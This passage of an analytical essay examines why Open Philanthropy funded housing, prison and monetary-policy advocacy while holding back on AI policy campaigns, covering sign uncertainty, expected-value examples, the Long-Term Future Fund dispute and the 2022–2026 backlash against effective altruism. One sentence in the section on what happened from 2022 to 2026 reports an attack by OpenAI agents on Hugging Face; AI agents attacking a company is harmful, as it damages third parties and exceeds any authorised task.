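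He gave two examples of the difficulty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or it might increase the risk by giving an advantage to AI developers in countries that have lower safety standards and cooperate less. Speeding up AI in general might help, because politics may be less of a zero-sum fight when economies grow faster. But it would leave less time to develop and test ways of managing the technology.

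Muehlhauser was unsure whether a successful AI policy campaign would do good or harm, which he called "sign uncertainty". The same kind of doubt had counted against a few other causes in 2014. By contrast, the staff who backed California YIMBY knew that legislators might reject its bills, but they were confident that more homes would do good.

### How a chance of harm changes the value of a grant

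In a footnote, Muehlhauser worked through the example of a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and otherwise does nothing. On average it produces 40 units (0.4 × 100), at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, but the average falls to 20 units (0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100), and each unit costs $50,000.

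When the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, the expected benefit is the chance of helping minus the chance of harming, multiplied by the size of the effect. The last two rows of the table are illustrative and do not come from Muehlhauser.

| $1 million grant | Chance of +100 | Chance of −100 | Expected units | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser's grant with no risk of harm | 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
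| Muehlhauser's grant with a risk of harm | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| Illustrative: closer odds | 25% | 15% | 10 | $100,000 |
| Illustrative: even odds | 20% | 20% | 0 | No price buys a benefit |

Muehlhauser wrote that uncertainty about whether an AI policy goal would do good or harm often pushed it below Open Philanthropy's bar for benefit per dollar. He also said that the organisation was still deciding where to set that bar for its longtermist grants, so nobody could say whether $100,000 per unit of benefit would have been too expensive.

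Higher stakes can make up for considerable uncertainty about whether a policy will help or hurt. The grant with closer odds costs four times as much per unit of expected benefit as the one that cannot do harm. If AI proves transformative, a good AI law could easily be worth more than four times as much as a good zoning law. A funder that takes those stakes seriously should be willing to back a policy with a 25% chance of helping and a 15% chance of hurting.

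If a policy is as likely to do harm as good, the expected benefit of funding it is zero however much is at stake, and if harm is more likely, higher stakes make the grant worse. Muehlhauser's argument is therefore strong only for policies he thought were about as likely to help as to harm. He did not publish odds for any real policy, so outsiders cannot check how many policies that was.

### Three bottlenecks

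In 2021 Muehlhauser wrote *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, a more candid account for readers who already knew effective altruism. He said the views were his own and might not be his employer's. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find good enough grants in AI governance to spend money as quickly as it wanted, and he blamed three bottlenecks.

- **Too few people.** He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist. About 6,500 people were active in effective altruism, and 40% of those surveyed put the long-term future first, which would make about 2,600. Far fewer had the skills to work on AI policy.
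- **Too little clarity about goals.** Open Philanthropy could have paid people who did not share its philosophy to pursue a policy it favoured, and most of its AI governance money already went to such people. But it did not know which policies to ask for.
- **Research that was hard to delegate.** Researchers who were not longtermists might have helped to find good goals. Muehlhauser found it difficult to define projects for them, mostly because people approach a question differently when they are thinking about the very long run.

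Each problem made the others harder to solve. There were so few longtermists that hardly anyone was available to work out the goals, and without goals it was hard to make good use of everyone else.

Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and they agreed on very little. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe less likely, and about whether developers could reliably give a superhuman system human values using roughly the methods that existed then. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, partly because the field had more veterans and so more opinions.

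He did not treat expert agreement as a requirement for spending money, and he thought experts disagreed because the questions were hard. His evidence came from private conversations within a small field, so readers had to take his word for how evenly opinion was divided. Open Philanthropy later commissioned a more systematic check, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. According to its *Publications* page, Rethink Priorities sent the survey to 229 people it believed knew the subject. It shared the summary of results only with people who requested access.

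One reader of the 2021 post, who had worked on helping governments make long-term decisions, thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic. When this reader asked people at several research groups, including GovAI and CSET, about gaps in the field, they repeatedly said that hardly anyone was working out which policies to pursue. The reader had found it fairly easy to identify useful goals, such as equipping officials to decide well in a crisis. One step towards that goal was to make named people responsible for the AI that armed forces buy.

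Muehlhauser replied that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but it usually failed to convince anyone who did not already lean towards its conclusions. Even the goal of better-informed government lacked consensus, though some critics thought it would not matter much and were less worried that it would do harm. The main obstacle to funding policies of that kind was that they looked too minor to be worth the money, rather than uncertainty about whether they would help or harm.

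### Was the direction clearer for housing and prisons?

It was much clearer which policies would help with housing than with AI. Berger recalled in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that many academics in the early and mid-2010s already believed zoning rules pushed up the cost of housing. Because this explanation was widely accepted and housing had hardly any campaigners, funding campaigners was the obvious thing to do. Campaigners for AI rules would have had to start without an agreed explanation of the problem.

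Prisons are a closer comparison, because Roodman was unsure whether imprisoning fewer people would raise or lower crime. But prisoners would gain their freedom and taxpayers would save money either way, so even in his worst case society would break even on small changes over a few years. Muehlhauser could not put a similar limit on the damage from a mistaken AI law.

In an article on Coefficient Giving's website, Roodman defended the decision to start the prison programme before he had finished his review. He called it "bounded rationality", the economist Herbert Simon's term for how people decide when their information is incomplete. Open Philanthropy could have defended an AI programme the same way, funding the most promising policies while it kept studying them.

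The defence works better for prisons because further study could settle some questions. Roodman could examine data on real sentences and crimes, but nobody could run a similar study of how regulation affects transformative AI, which did not exist yet.

### Did the funder apply the same standard to the Fed?

Open Philanthropy was also unsure about the direction of monetary policy, but it funded advocacy there anyway. In November 2019, according to Good Ventures, it still had doubts about what the Fed should do in the short term, but it recommended another $600,000 over two years for the Fed Up campaign.

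There are good reasons to accept more doubt about interest rate policy than about AI policy. The Fed can reverse a bad decision at a later meeting, and unemployment and inflation figures show within a few years whether it has gone too far. Economists may still argue about the cause, as they did over the inflation of 2021. Staff also expected Fed Up to shift policy only slightly. An AI law that pushed developers into less careful countries might be harder to undo, and the harm might not be apparent until those developers had built something dangerous.

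However, Berger's general defence of Fed Up, that good arguments sway officials more than bad ones, also applies to AI. Either officials recognise sound arguments well enough that a funder could have backed AI campaigners on the same basis, or the case for Fed Up was weaker than Berger thought.

The standard therefore differed between programmes, at least in how much doubts counted. Different people were also applying it, and neither Berger nor Muehlhauser said how sure a funder must be that a policy is good before paying someone to campaign for it.

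### Does judging policies by their distant effects create the doubt?

Muehlhauser judged an AI policy by whether it would improve the outcome of transformative AI. Many AI policies are easier to assess by their immediate effects. A rule against racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, for example, could help defendants within a year or two. But Muehlhauser would have had to ask how such a rule affects the development of much more powerful systems. It might make no difference, or it might slightly help a less careful competitor.

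Open Philanthropy would have had similar doubts about its other programmes if it had looked as far ahead when assessing them. *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety* (Berger and Oehlsen, 2025) counts faster innovation as a possible benefit of housing reform, because reform lets more people live in productive cities. But companies build AI in some of those cities, and if faster AI progress is dangerous, part of that benefit is a harm. The staff who estimated the value of a new home in California left AI out of the calculation.

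Open Philanthropy did confront the problem in its grants for improving how science works. Better science brings new medicines, but it could also help someone engineer a pandemic. Matt Clancy compared the benefits with the dangers and found that the benefits were far larger if he set aside the most extreme risks, which are very hard to forecast. The biosecurity team thought the forecasts he used badly underestimated the danger. Berger and Oehlsen reported a compromise in which about 20% of this grant money goes to projects that should also make biology safer. They believed this was enough for the grants as a whole to reduce biological risk.

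Open Philanthropy could have hedged this way instead of holding back, by pairing a policy that might speed up AI development with others that made it safer. To do that, it would have needed some idea of which policies would have which effect.

Whether a policy seemed helpful depended on the goal it was judged by, as skilled immigration shows. In April 2023 Muehlhauser, in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, said he was unsure whether admitting more highly skilled workers to the United States would be good for AI safety. It would mostly move talent between countries, but those workers might advance AI faster in America than elsewhere. Six months later the innovation programme made its first grant for skilled migrants' visas. Muehlhauser's doubt did not prevent the grant because the programme judged the work mainly by what it would do for science and growth.

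A distant goal does not fully explain the problem, though. Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics was also longtermist, and Muehlhauser found it easier to reach a clear strategy there. He also met sign uncertainty less often in grants for technical research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. AI policy was harder because many policies change how fast AI is developed or in which countries, and the experts disagreed about which changes would be good.

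People who care only about the present generation face the same problem. They also want to avoid extinction, as another reader of *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* pointed out, and would find it just as hard to work out whether a law makes extinction more likely.

### When does waiting make sense?

A funder that does not know whether a policy is good can try to find out before paying for a campaign. The illustrative grant described earlier has a 25% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of doing equal harm, so funding it now gives an expected 10 units. If research could first reveal which result to expect, the funder would go ahead only in the good case and expect 25 units (0.25 × 100).

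If the political opportunity will disappear by a certain date and the research costs nothing, waiting is better only if the chance of getting the answer by then is above 40%, because acting now is worth 10 units and acting with the answer is worth 25 (10 ÷ 25). For a policy with a 40% chance of helping and only a 5% chance of harming, which is closer to the situation in housing, that chance must be above 87.5% (35 ÷ 40). If a policy is as likely to harm as to help, acting now is worth nothing on average, so any chance of learning the answer justifies waiting.

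Waiting was therefore reasonable for the policies Muehlhauser was most torn about, as long as research had some chance of success. But in 2021 he said that several people, including him, had spent years trying to work out which goals were worth pursuing, and he was not sure they understood the question much better than when they began. Some recent work had helped a little, such as forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive and CSET's studies of the computer chip supply, but none of it had made the right goals much clearer.

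Besides research, his plan called for people to spend the time building skills and a reputation for good service, so that they would hold useful positions when the important decisions came. He called that period "AI crunch time". He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Officials in the United States and China would make many of the decisions, along with the leading AI companies and perhaps a few chip makers.

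Skilled people in good positions can be useful whichever of many policies turns out to help, so this plan is more robust than relying on research alone. They still need to know what to recommend, and Muehlhauser hoped they would learn this from experience and events. But if crunch time began near the early end of his range, the first cohorts would have had only about four years to learn.

In April 2023, Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed and listed 12 policies that he tentatively thought would help, including licences for developing the most advanced models and mandatory reporting of AI incidents. He was again giving his own opinion, and he warned that any of the policies could do more harm than good. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately.

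Such judgements could also easily change. A year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. He then concluded from new analysis that they were probably harmful, partly because they would bring powerful AI sooner, and he said that more analysis "could flip me back". If Open Philanthropy had funded a campaign for those subsidies in early 2022, its own specialist would have opposed the campaign's goal by the spring of 2023.

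This reasoning is a stronger objection to some policies on Muehlhauser's list than to others. The dispute over whether slower progress is safer matters a great deal for subsidies but much less for incident reporting, which mainly helps regulators learn what has gone wrong. In his posts from 2020 and 2021, Muehlhauser does not explain why a modest rule like incident reporting would have been too uncertain to support.

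Specialists could also agree on specific precautions. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reported overwhelming support among 51 experts for several safety practices, including assessing a model's risks before release and letting outsiders audit it. The questions were about what AI companies should do, and an expert can favour a practice without favouring a law that requires it. Still, the result suggests that disagreement about the long-run future had not prevented agreement about sensible next steps.

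The broader uncertainty remains. Marsh still called near-term AI policy confusing in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, and found that some initially promising proposals fail when one traces their effects through possible futures.

Open Philanthropy stood by its early reasoning in 2025. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's questions from 2020 as a description of "profound uncertainty". They said this uncertainty had led Open Philanthropy to support academic research, new institutions and training. They also considered it a strength that Open Philanthropy had funded many people who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies.

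They acknowledged that experts still disagreed about how different policies would affect the risks and benefits of AI, but they now saw value in proposals, such as the California bill SB 53, to make large developers adopt safety practices. They attributed this change to faster progress in AI, wider agreement about the worst dangers, new evidence that those dangers were real, and AI's growing importance in international politics. These developments suggest that the problem is more serious and urgent, but they do not settle whether regulation would shift development to less careful countries, one of the questions that had made Muehlhauser hesitate.

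## Could early AI advocacy have done harm?

Campaigning for a good policy too early or too clumsily can do harm. Karnofsky worried about this in 2016, when he announced on Open Philanthropy's website that the dangers of advanced AI would get more senior staff time that year than any other cause. He warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good. He thought government regulation of AI at that point would probably be "unhelpful or even counterproductive".

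### Why 2016 seemed too soon

Karnofsky put the chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years at at least 10%. But he thought the systems of 2016 posed few risks and did a lot of good, and he expected better ones to improve medical diagnosis, prevent road accidents and speed up science. A law passed that year would have slowed useful systems to guard against dangerous ones that nobody yet knew how to build. It might also have driven research underground or abroad.

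He also worried that people paid by Open Philanthropy to think about how AI might be misused would have a motive to draw as much attention to the subject as possible. Press coverage had already exaggerated the risks, and he believed people trying to raise the alarm were partly responsible. More such coverage could lead to premature regulation, and researchers who opposed regulation might become hostile to any discussion of the risks.

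Losing those researchers would have undermined the whole programme, because Karnofsky wanted leading AI scientists to take charge of technical safety work, which few of them were doing. His team requested 35 conversations with people in the field and held 25. Most of those people had spent little time on the risks but seemed broadly sympathetic. The team found fewer strong sceptics than it expected, although a few prominent researchers it suspected of scepticism declined to talk. Opinion in the field was still forming, so a clumsy campaign could have turned it against safety work.

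Karnofsky thought premature regulation was already "a live risk", so he was still interested in funding institutions that would publicly analyse whether and when governments should intervene. He would have accepted it if these institutions only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

### How a campaign could backfire

Early advocacy could do harm in several ways, and some of them do not require the campaign to succeed.

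| Possible harm | Does it require a new law? | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Useful AI systems arrive later | Yes | Rules that cover only dangerous uses |
| Research moves abroad or underground | Yes | Similar rules in other countries |
| A badly designed law stays in force | Yes | Legislators who are willing to amend it |
| AI experts turn against safety work | No | Experts who help to design the policy |
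| One party adopts the cause and the other opposes it | No | Allies in both parties |

Karnofsky's 2016 post covers the risks of slowing progress, driving research elsewhere and making experts hostile. A badly designed law is another risk, which follows from his point about timing. Legislators in 2016 would have had to define dangerous AI six years before ChatGPT came out. Companies and agencies would then have adapted to that definition, and Congress might have considered the problem solved.

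Hits-based giving rests on the assumption that a failed grant loses only the money. That is a fair assumption for harms that only a law can cause, since a bill that never passes slows nobody down. But a failed campaign can still offend experts or divide the parties. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law worth 100 units of benefit. If failure does no harm, the campaign is worth 10 units on average (0.1 × 100). If failure sets the cause back by 12 units, the average falls to −0.8 units (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 12).

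Harm from failed campaigns is especially important for longshots because they fail so often. At even odds, a failure would have to do 100 units of harm to cancel the gain from a success, but at longer odds less harm per failure would be enough. A funder that likes longshots therefore needs to know the lasting effects of a failed campaign.

### The Long-Term Future Fund dispute

People who wanted to start AI policy groups met this kind of caution at the Long-Term Future Fund. Sam Hilton, who worked on policy in Britain, complained in *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund* (2022) that the fund hardly ever paid for new policy projects. He could find only one grant for influencing policy in its published reports, his own from 2019, and the fund told him of at least one more. Rejected applicants reported being given strange explanations, such as that the fund saw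 serious risks but could not say what they were, or that an anonymous adviser had vetoed the project. One worry was that a successful project might be hard to shut down if the fund came to dislike it.

Asya Bergal, the fund's chair, confirmed much of this. She said the fund regularly supported research on policy, but she set a much higher bar for projects that deal directly with policymakers. She could think of three grants for such work in the previous year, two of them to new projects. She preferred experienced applicants, and she was more reluctant to fund organisations than other projects because organisations tend to survive after a funder loses faith in them.

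Bergal listed four ways in which such projects could do harm:

- They could push harmful policies.
- They could make important issues partisan.
- They could leave officials thinking that people who care about the long-term future are incompetent or unpleasant to work with.
- They could "take up the space", so that better advocates who came later would feel obliged to work through the existing group.

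Another commenter, who knew how several effective-altruist funders made decisions, thought the funders overrated these dangers. The commenter argued that bad ideas are hard to enact because lobbyists, officials and the press all fight over any serious proposal. Incompetent advocates rarely get far, and politicians deal with so many groups that one more takes up little of their attention. The commenter also said that funders almost never considered the risk that if they stayed away, officials would listen to someone worse.

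Bergal agreed that most grants were very unlikely to lead to harmful laws or partisanship, but she still saw first impressions as a risk. She said that people who want to meet policymakers often succeed, and that the policymakers form a view of them whether or not the policy makes progress. She had also seen early projects discourage later ones in other parts of effective altruism.

She added that none of the rejected projects she remembered had much potential, because "we don't have very good concrete asks" on AI. Muehlhauser had the same doubt about which policies would help. This doubt made the other risks matter more, because a funder who expects little benefit from a proposal will reject it over even a small chance of embarrassment.

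Hilton disagreed that there were few good policies to ask for. In two years of policy work he had never run out of low-risk requests on AI, such as caution in military uses and incentives for government to hire staff who understand risk. His grant had supported an all-party group in the British Parliament, which by his estimate won a policy change for roughly every £35,000 it spent. An all-party group is also a sensible precaution against partisanship. But Hilton conceded that AI policy in Britain had a very small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, so his view of the benefits was similar to Bergal's.

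He was more worried about how the fund used its advisers. Policy experts disagree, and if each can block a grant, few will get through. If two advisers each reject half of all proposals for unrelated reasons, only a quarter pass. Someone from the fund answered that it rarely consulted more than one or two experts, but admitted that a negative opinion usually ended a policy application.

Muehlhauser said he broadly disagreed with Hilton and broadly agreed with Bergal, but did not say which of her reasons he shared. (Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, had separate doubts about work inside government.) Hilton replied that he did not know how much of his own complaint applied to Open Philanthropy.

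The two funders were close but separate. Bergal became the fund's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy's staff that April, according to EA Funds, the organisation that ran the fund. Open Philanthropy supplied a substantial part of the fund's budget, though most of the fund's money over the years came from other donors. In 2023 they decided to separate further, and Bergal planned to step down as chair that October. One reason was that some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than Open Philanthropy's grantmaker for EA Funds considered necessary. The dispute is good evidence of how people at Open Philanthropy thought about policy advocacy, but it does not establish what rule Open Philanthropy itself followed.

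The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) has since closed, and EA Funds launched a successor for AI projects in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing manager said that other funders had entered the field and that the managers wanted to do other work. The manager was also tired of legal and reputational complications, and said that some of the most exciting grants, including those for work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy, had taken up a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the charity that housed the fund.

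### First impressions

Open Philanthropy had little reason to fear that its grants would make the politics of immigration much worse. Americans were already bitterly divided over the issue, and its grant to ImmigrationWorks was only $285,000.

Prison reform was also a partisan subject with a long history, but it is a harder case for the funder to explain. The opportunity there depended on a rare agreement between conservatives and liberals, which a careless campaign could have destroyed. Open Philanthropy still gave most of the money to groups that pressured officials from outside, including one that conservatives strongly objected to. It also funded Fed Up, accepting the risk of a backlash in which inflation hawks organised better.

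Bad advocacy does more harm to a new subject than to an established one. Someone who has argued about prisons for 20 years will not change sides because of one bad campaigner. Few politicians in 2016 had any opinion about catastrophic risks from AI, so the first people to raise the subject could have made it look serious or ridiculous. But good advocacy also helps a new subject more. Novelty is therefore a reason to choose advocates carefully, and it is a reason to wait only if a funder can't find good ones or expects better ones later.

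Housing campaigners could recover from a defeat. California's 2018 bill to allow apartments near transit stops died in committee, but a similar law passed seven years later. In the meantime, reformers worked in other states and found new allies. Legislators already knew what apartment buildings were, so the defeat did not leave them with a false idea of the subject.

AI bills may be easier to retry than Bergal's concern about first impressions suggests, because congressional staff change jobs often and elections bring in new members. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of an AI bill called the FRONTIER Act, according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. The greater problem is that a failed campaign can damage the reputation of the people behind it, and almost everyone who worked on catastrophic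 risks from AI before 2023 belonged to the same small network.

### What happened from 2022 to 2026

Carrick Flynn's 2022 run for Congress was an early test. He ran as a Democrat on effective-altruist themes, with support from two of the party's largest donors. The commenter who had challenged Bergal called the campaign one of the riskiest things the movement had ever done, but observed that it had not made longtermism a partisan issue. This is only weak reassurance, because Flynn lost the primary and no Republican had to campaign against him.

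The commenter was also writing before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the best-known figure in effective altruism, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud (*Effective Altruism*, The Standard). His crime was unrelated to AI policy, but it hurt people who worked in that field. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) describes how Daniel Colson, once an active leader in the movement, tried to distance himself from it when he launched an institute to press for political action on AI.

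In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the findings. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators for help with AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. Critics saw a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain technology companies immediately.

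By then a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service was running the fellowships, with start-up money from Open Philanthropy, which had preferred these placements to public campaigning. Open Philanthropy had advertised its own earlier fellowship publicly, but Lazzaro still described the influence as covert. Careful, indirect work had therefore made the bad first impression that Bergal feared advocacy would make. Advocacy is easier to defend in one respect, because a registered lobbyist has to disclose who is paying and for what.

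Some policy professionals formed a poor opinion of effective altruism. A researcher at RAND told VentureBeat in early 2024 that the movement's beliefs were not "particularly helpful". Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into" Washington. Members of Congress had also raised concerns about a planned research partnership between RAND and the federal standards institute, NIST.

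The criticism later became more political. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation retold the Politico story as one about a left-wing billionaire's organisation. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* attacked Horizon again, this time over fellows who had worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices decide what fellows do. It had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. One host, the Republican senator Jim Banks, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips, though nobody has shown that his fellow contributed to it.

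The Trump administration joined the criticism of effective altruism in 2026. In April the newsletter The Dossier accused a conservative-sounding group called Humans First of being a front for effective altruists, and reported that the White House adviser David Sacks had shared the story. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, and right-wing commentators started tracing who funded calls for a slowdown. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* describes how they first looked at non-profits such as METR, which tests AI systems, and then at the whole movement. A White House memo accused effective altruists of preferring "shrimp over families", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

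The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, claimed that effective altruists had planned the campaign for a slowdown in advance. Its evidence was mostly past jobs, shared donors and user accounts on the movement's forum. These links show that the people knew one another, but not that they planned the campaign.

Trump's officials accused effective altruism of exaggerating the dangers of AI, while opponents on the left had nearly the opposite complaint. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in the New Republic article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power. The critics of 2023 had likewise feared that Open Philanthropy would protect technology companies from regulation. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics of the administration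 called its attacks on the movement a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

### Which fears came true

The fear that early advocacy would make a bad impression turned out to be the most realistic one. Officials, journalists and rival companies came to see the people working on catastrophic risks as a rich, strange and secretive group, and opponents used that image to argue against the group's proposals.

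The fear of partisanship was partly justified. A Republican administration treated the movement as an enemy, but both parties kept producing bills on AI. On 23 July 2026, the day Obernolte introduced his amended bill, the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced another in response to the OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. Banks had also written letters with the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren about chip sales to China.

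There is less evidence for Karnofsky's fear of alienating the experts. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, harshly criticized effective altruism in a VentureBeat interview. But in July 2026, by The Stanford Review's count, 1,300 employees of America's leading AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Open Philanthropy's years of caution may have helped keep researchers friendly, so their support does not prove that an early campaign would have been harmless.

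These events provide almost no evidence about whether early AI advocacy would have delayed useful systems, driven research abroad or led to bad laws that last, because testing those fears would have required an early law.

### Would earlier campaigns have changed the reaction?

Earlier advocacy would probably not have caused a much larger backlash. The critics did not care much whether a grant paid for lobbying, research or a salary. They attacked METR for its place in the network and Horizon for its fellows. A few campaign grants from 2018 would have added to the ample material they already had. The attacks grew as more money went into AI and the warnings about it became stronger, and FTX would have collapsed with or without earlier advocacy.

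Early advocacy might have softened the reaction a little. Critics could easily call Humans First a fake because it was new and, in The Dossier's account, staff from a safety organisation had founded it. A group with ten years of open lobbying, its own members and allies in both parties would have been harder to dismiss. But hardly anyone else funded such work before 2023, so Open Philanthropy would probably have been the main donor to any early group. The group would have needed other donors before 2023 to avoid the same accusations.

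## Did distrust of government, or the funder's own make-up, explain the difference?

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for holding back on AI campaigns. It did not know which policies would help, and it feared that clumsy advocacy would do harm. Other possible explanations concern the decision-makers' views of government, their knowledge of politics, the people they could find to fund, and their closeness to the AI companies. Of these, Open Philanthropy itself stressed only the shortage of people to fund. The links between the other three and its restraint on AI are inferred, even where the underlying facts are on record.

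### Habryka's case against working inside government

Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, made the clearest case for distrust, though he spoke for himself and not for Open Philanthropy. In the discussion under *Some concerns about policy work funding and the Long Term Future Fund*, he called himself probably the most sceptical of the fund's managers about policy work. He was most doubtful about placing analysts inside government institutions, or getting smarter people into government in general. He had seen such plans fail a good number of times, and many policy people he interviewed told him they found it very hard to think clearly while working in government.

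He also objected morally to trying to "get our guys into government", which struck him as a kind of power-seeking that was somewhat uncooperative and bad for the movement's thinking. Presumably he meant that a group that fills offices with its members gains power nobody else agreed to give it, and that members with careers to protect become less honest with themselves. One manager, apparently Habryka again, took policy applicants' requests for secrecy as some evidence that their projects were adversarial.

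Habryka did not reject all policy work. When a reader mentioned removing lead from the air, someone on the fund's side replied that a concrete policy of that size would probably be exciting to fund. Habryka also asked technical AI safety researchers the same hard questions, though he thought their work was more likely to succeed and that bad research did less damage than bad advocacy.

Habryka's views had little influence even at his own fund. Bergal, who chose which manager assessed each application, said he had led the assessment of almost none, and perhaps none, of the policy grants. His views also fit Open Philanthropy's record badly. It paid to place fellows in the Senate and federal agencies, and it backed former officials at CSET. Anyone who shared Habryka's doubts would have cut that work first. Open Philanthropy instead avoided campaigns from outside government, where advocates don't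 have to fit in with an agency.

A general distrust of government is even harder to find in the domestic programmes. Karnofsky chose policy in 2014 because governments had far more money and power than any donor, and he wanted to influence how they used them.

### Removing rules and adding them

A narrower distrust is a more plausible explanation. Someone may trust officials to stop doing something harmful but not to do something new and difficult. Open Philanthropy did not explain its choices this way, but the policies its grantees and staff favoured differed in what they required of officials.

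| Area | A policy that grantees or staff favoured | What officials would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Allow denser building | Stop blocking private builders |
| Criminal justice | Treat some felonies as misdemeanours | Imprison fewer people |
| Immigration | More visas for lower-skill workers | Turn fewer workers away |
| Macroeconomic policy | Low interest rates until full employment | Use an existing power differently |
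| AI | Licences for the most advanced models, which Muehlhauser tentatively proposed in 2023 | Define, test and supervise a new technology |

A city that drops a limit on floor space can leave builders and tenants to work out what to build. A state that turns a felony into a misdemeanour already has courts that handle misdemeanours. An AI licensing office, by contrast, would have to decide which models count as advanced, compete with rich companies for people able to test them, and revise its tests as the technology changed. If it did this badly, it could delay harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

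Some domestic reforms also required government to do more. Hawaii's HOPE programme added random drug tests to the courts' work, and California's housing laws had the state overrule cities. But the officials involved were already familiar with drug tests and building permits.

Macroeconomic policy is the best test, because the Fed Up campaign wanted a committee of experts to make better judgments about when to raise interest rates, not fewer rules. Other grantees worked on automatic stabilisers, which raise government spending in a recession. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund advocacy that depended on officials acting wisely. The Fed, however, already had a legal mandate, a large research staff and regular figures on jobs and prices. No American agency had anything similar for advanced AI before 2023. So a weaker form of the contrast still holds, in that it is easier to ask an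 existing institution to use its powers differently than to ask government to create a new one.

Even in that form, distrust of government may not have been what stopped AI grants, because people at the Long-Term Future Fund could accept a more active government when they knew what it should do. They were more comfortable with pandemic preparedness, which also requires governments to do new and technical things. One of them thought the field was "much less conceptually confused" about biosecurity policy than about AI policy, and saw a case for pushing parts of the Apollo report, a set of American biodefence proposals.

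### Separate budgets and separate tests

Open Philanthropy could justify its prison grants and its AI grants by different standards, because it divided its money between causes through what it called "worldview diversification". Karnofsky set out this method in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), where he used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour charities for the global poor, and another might favour preventing catastrophes that threaten future generations. Karnofsky found several worldviews plausible, so he wanted to put substantial money behind each.

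He thought this made sense only for a large funder that was very unsure which worldview was right and would get much less from each extra dollar if it spent everything on one. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and that giving any of them ten times as much money only doubles what it achieves. Putting the whole budget into the best one yields 10 units of good (5 × 2), while splitting it evenly yields 14 (5 from the best and 1 from each of the other nine).

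Good Ventures planned to divide its money into "buckets" and to imagine that each belonged to a different person with different values. Each bucket would have its own standard for deciding whether to make a grant or save the money. The foundation's *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares the arrangement to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to share any winnings. In early 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its available capital for the longtermist buckets, and at least $50 million a year for policy causes over the next five years or so.

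Open Philanthropy compared grants meant to help people alive today with cash transfers through GiveDirectly. Karnofsky told the philosopher Will MacAskill, in *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), that his staff had spent months looking for a longtermist equivalent, something useful that could absorb almost any amount of money. They chose technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly in a pandemic. They guessed that it could absorb more than $10 billion and would cost $245 trillion for each extinction prevented. Karnofsky stressed how rough these figures were, and he expected most longtermist spending to do better.

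At that price, the first CSET grant of $55 million would have been worth making if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about one in 4.5 million ($55 million ÷ $245 trillion), a change nobody could observe.

To meet the longtermist standard, an AI campaign needed only an expected benefit clearly above zero, but Muehlhauser often couldn't tell whether a policy's expected benefit was above or below zero. Because the budgets were separate, Open Philanthropy could treat domestic and AI policy so differently without having to reconcile the two approaches. But the standard didn't rule out advocacy, so separate budgets don't explain why Open Philanthropy chose research for AI.

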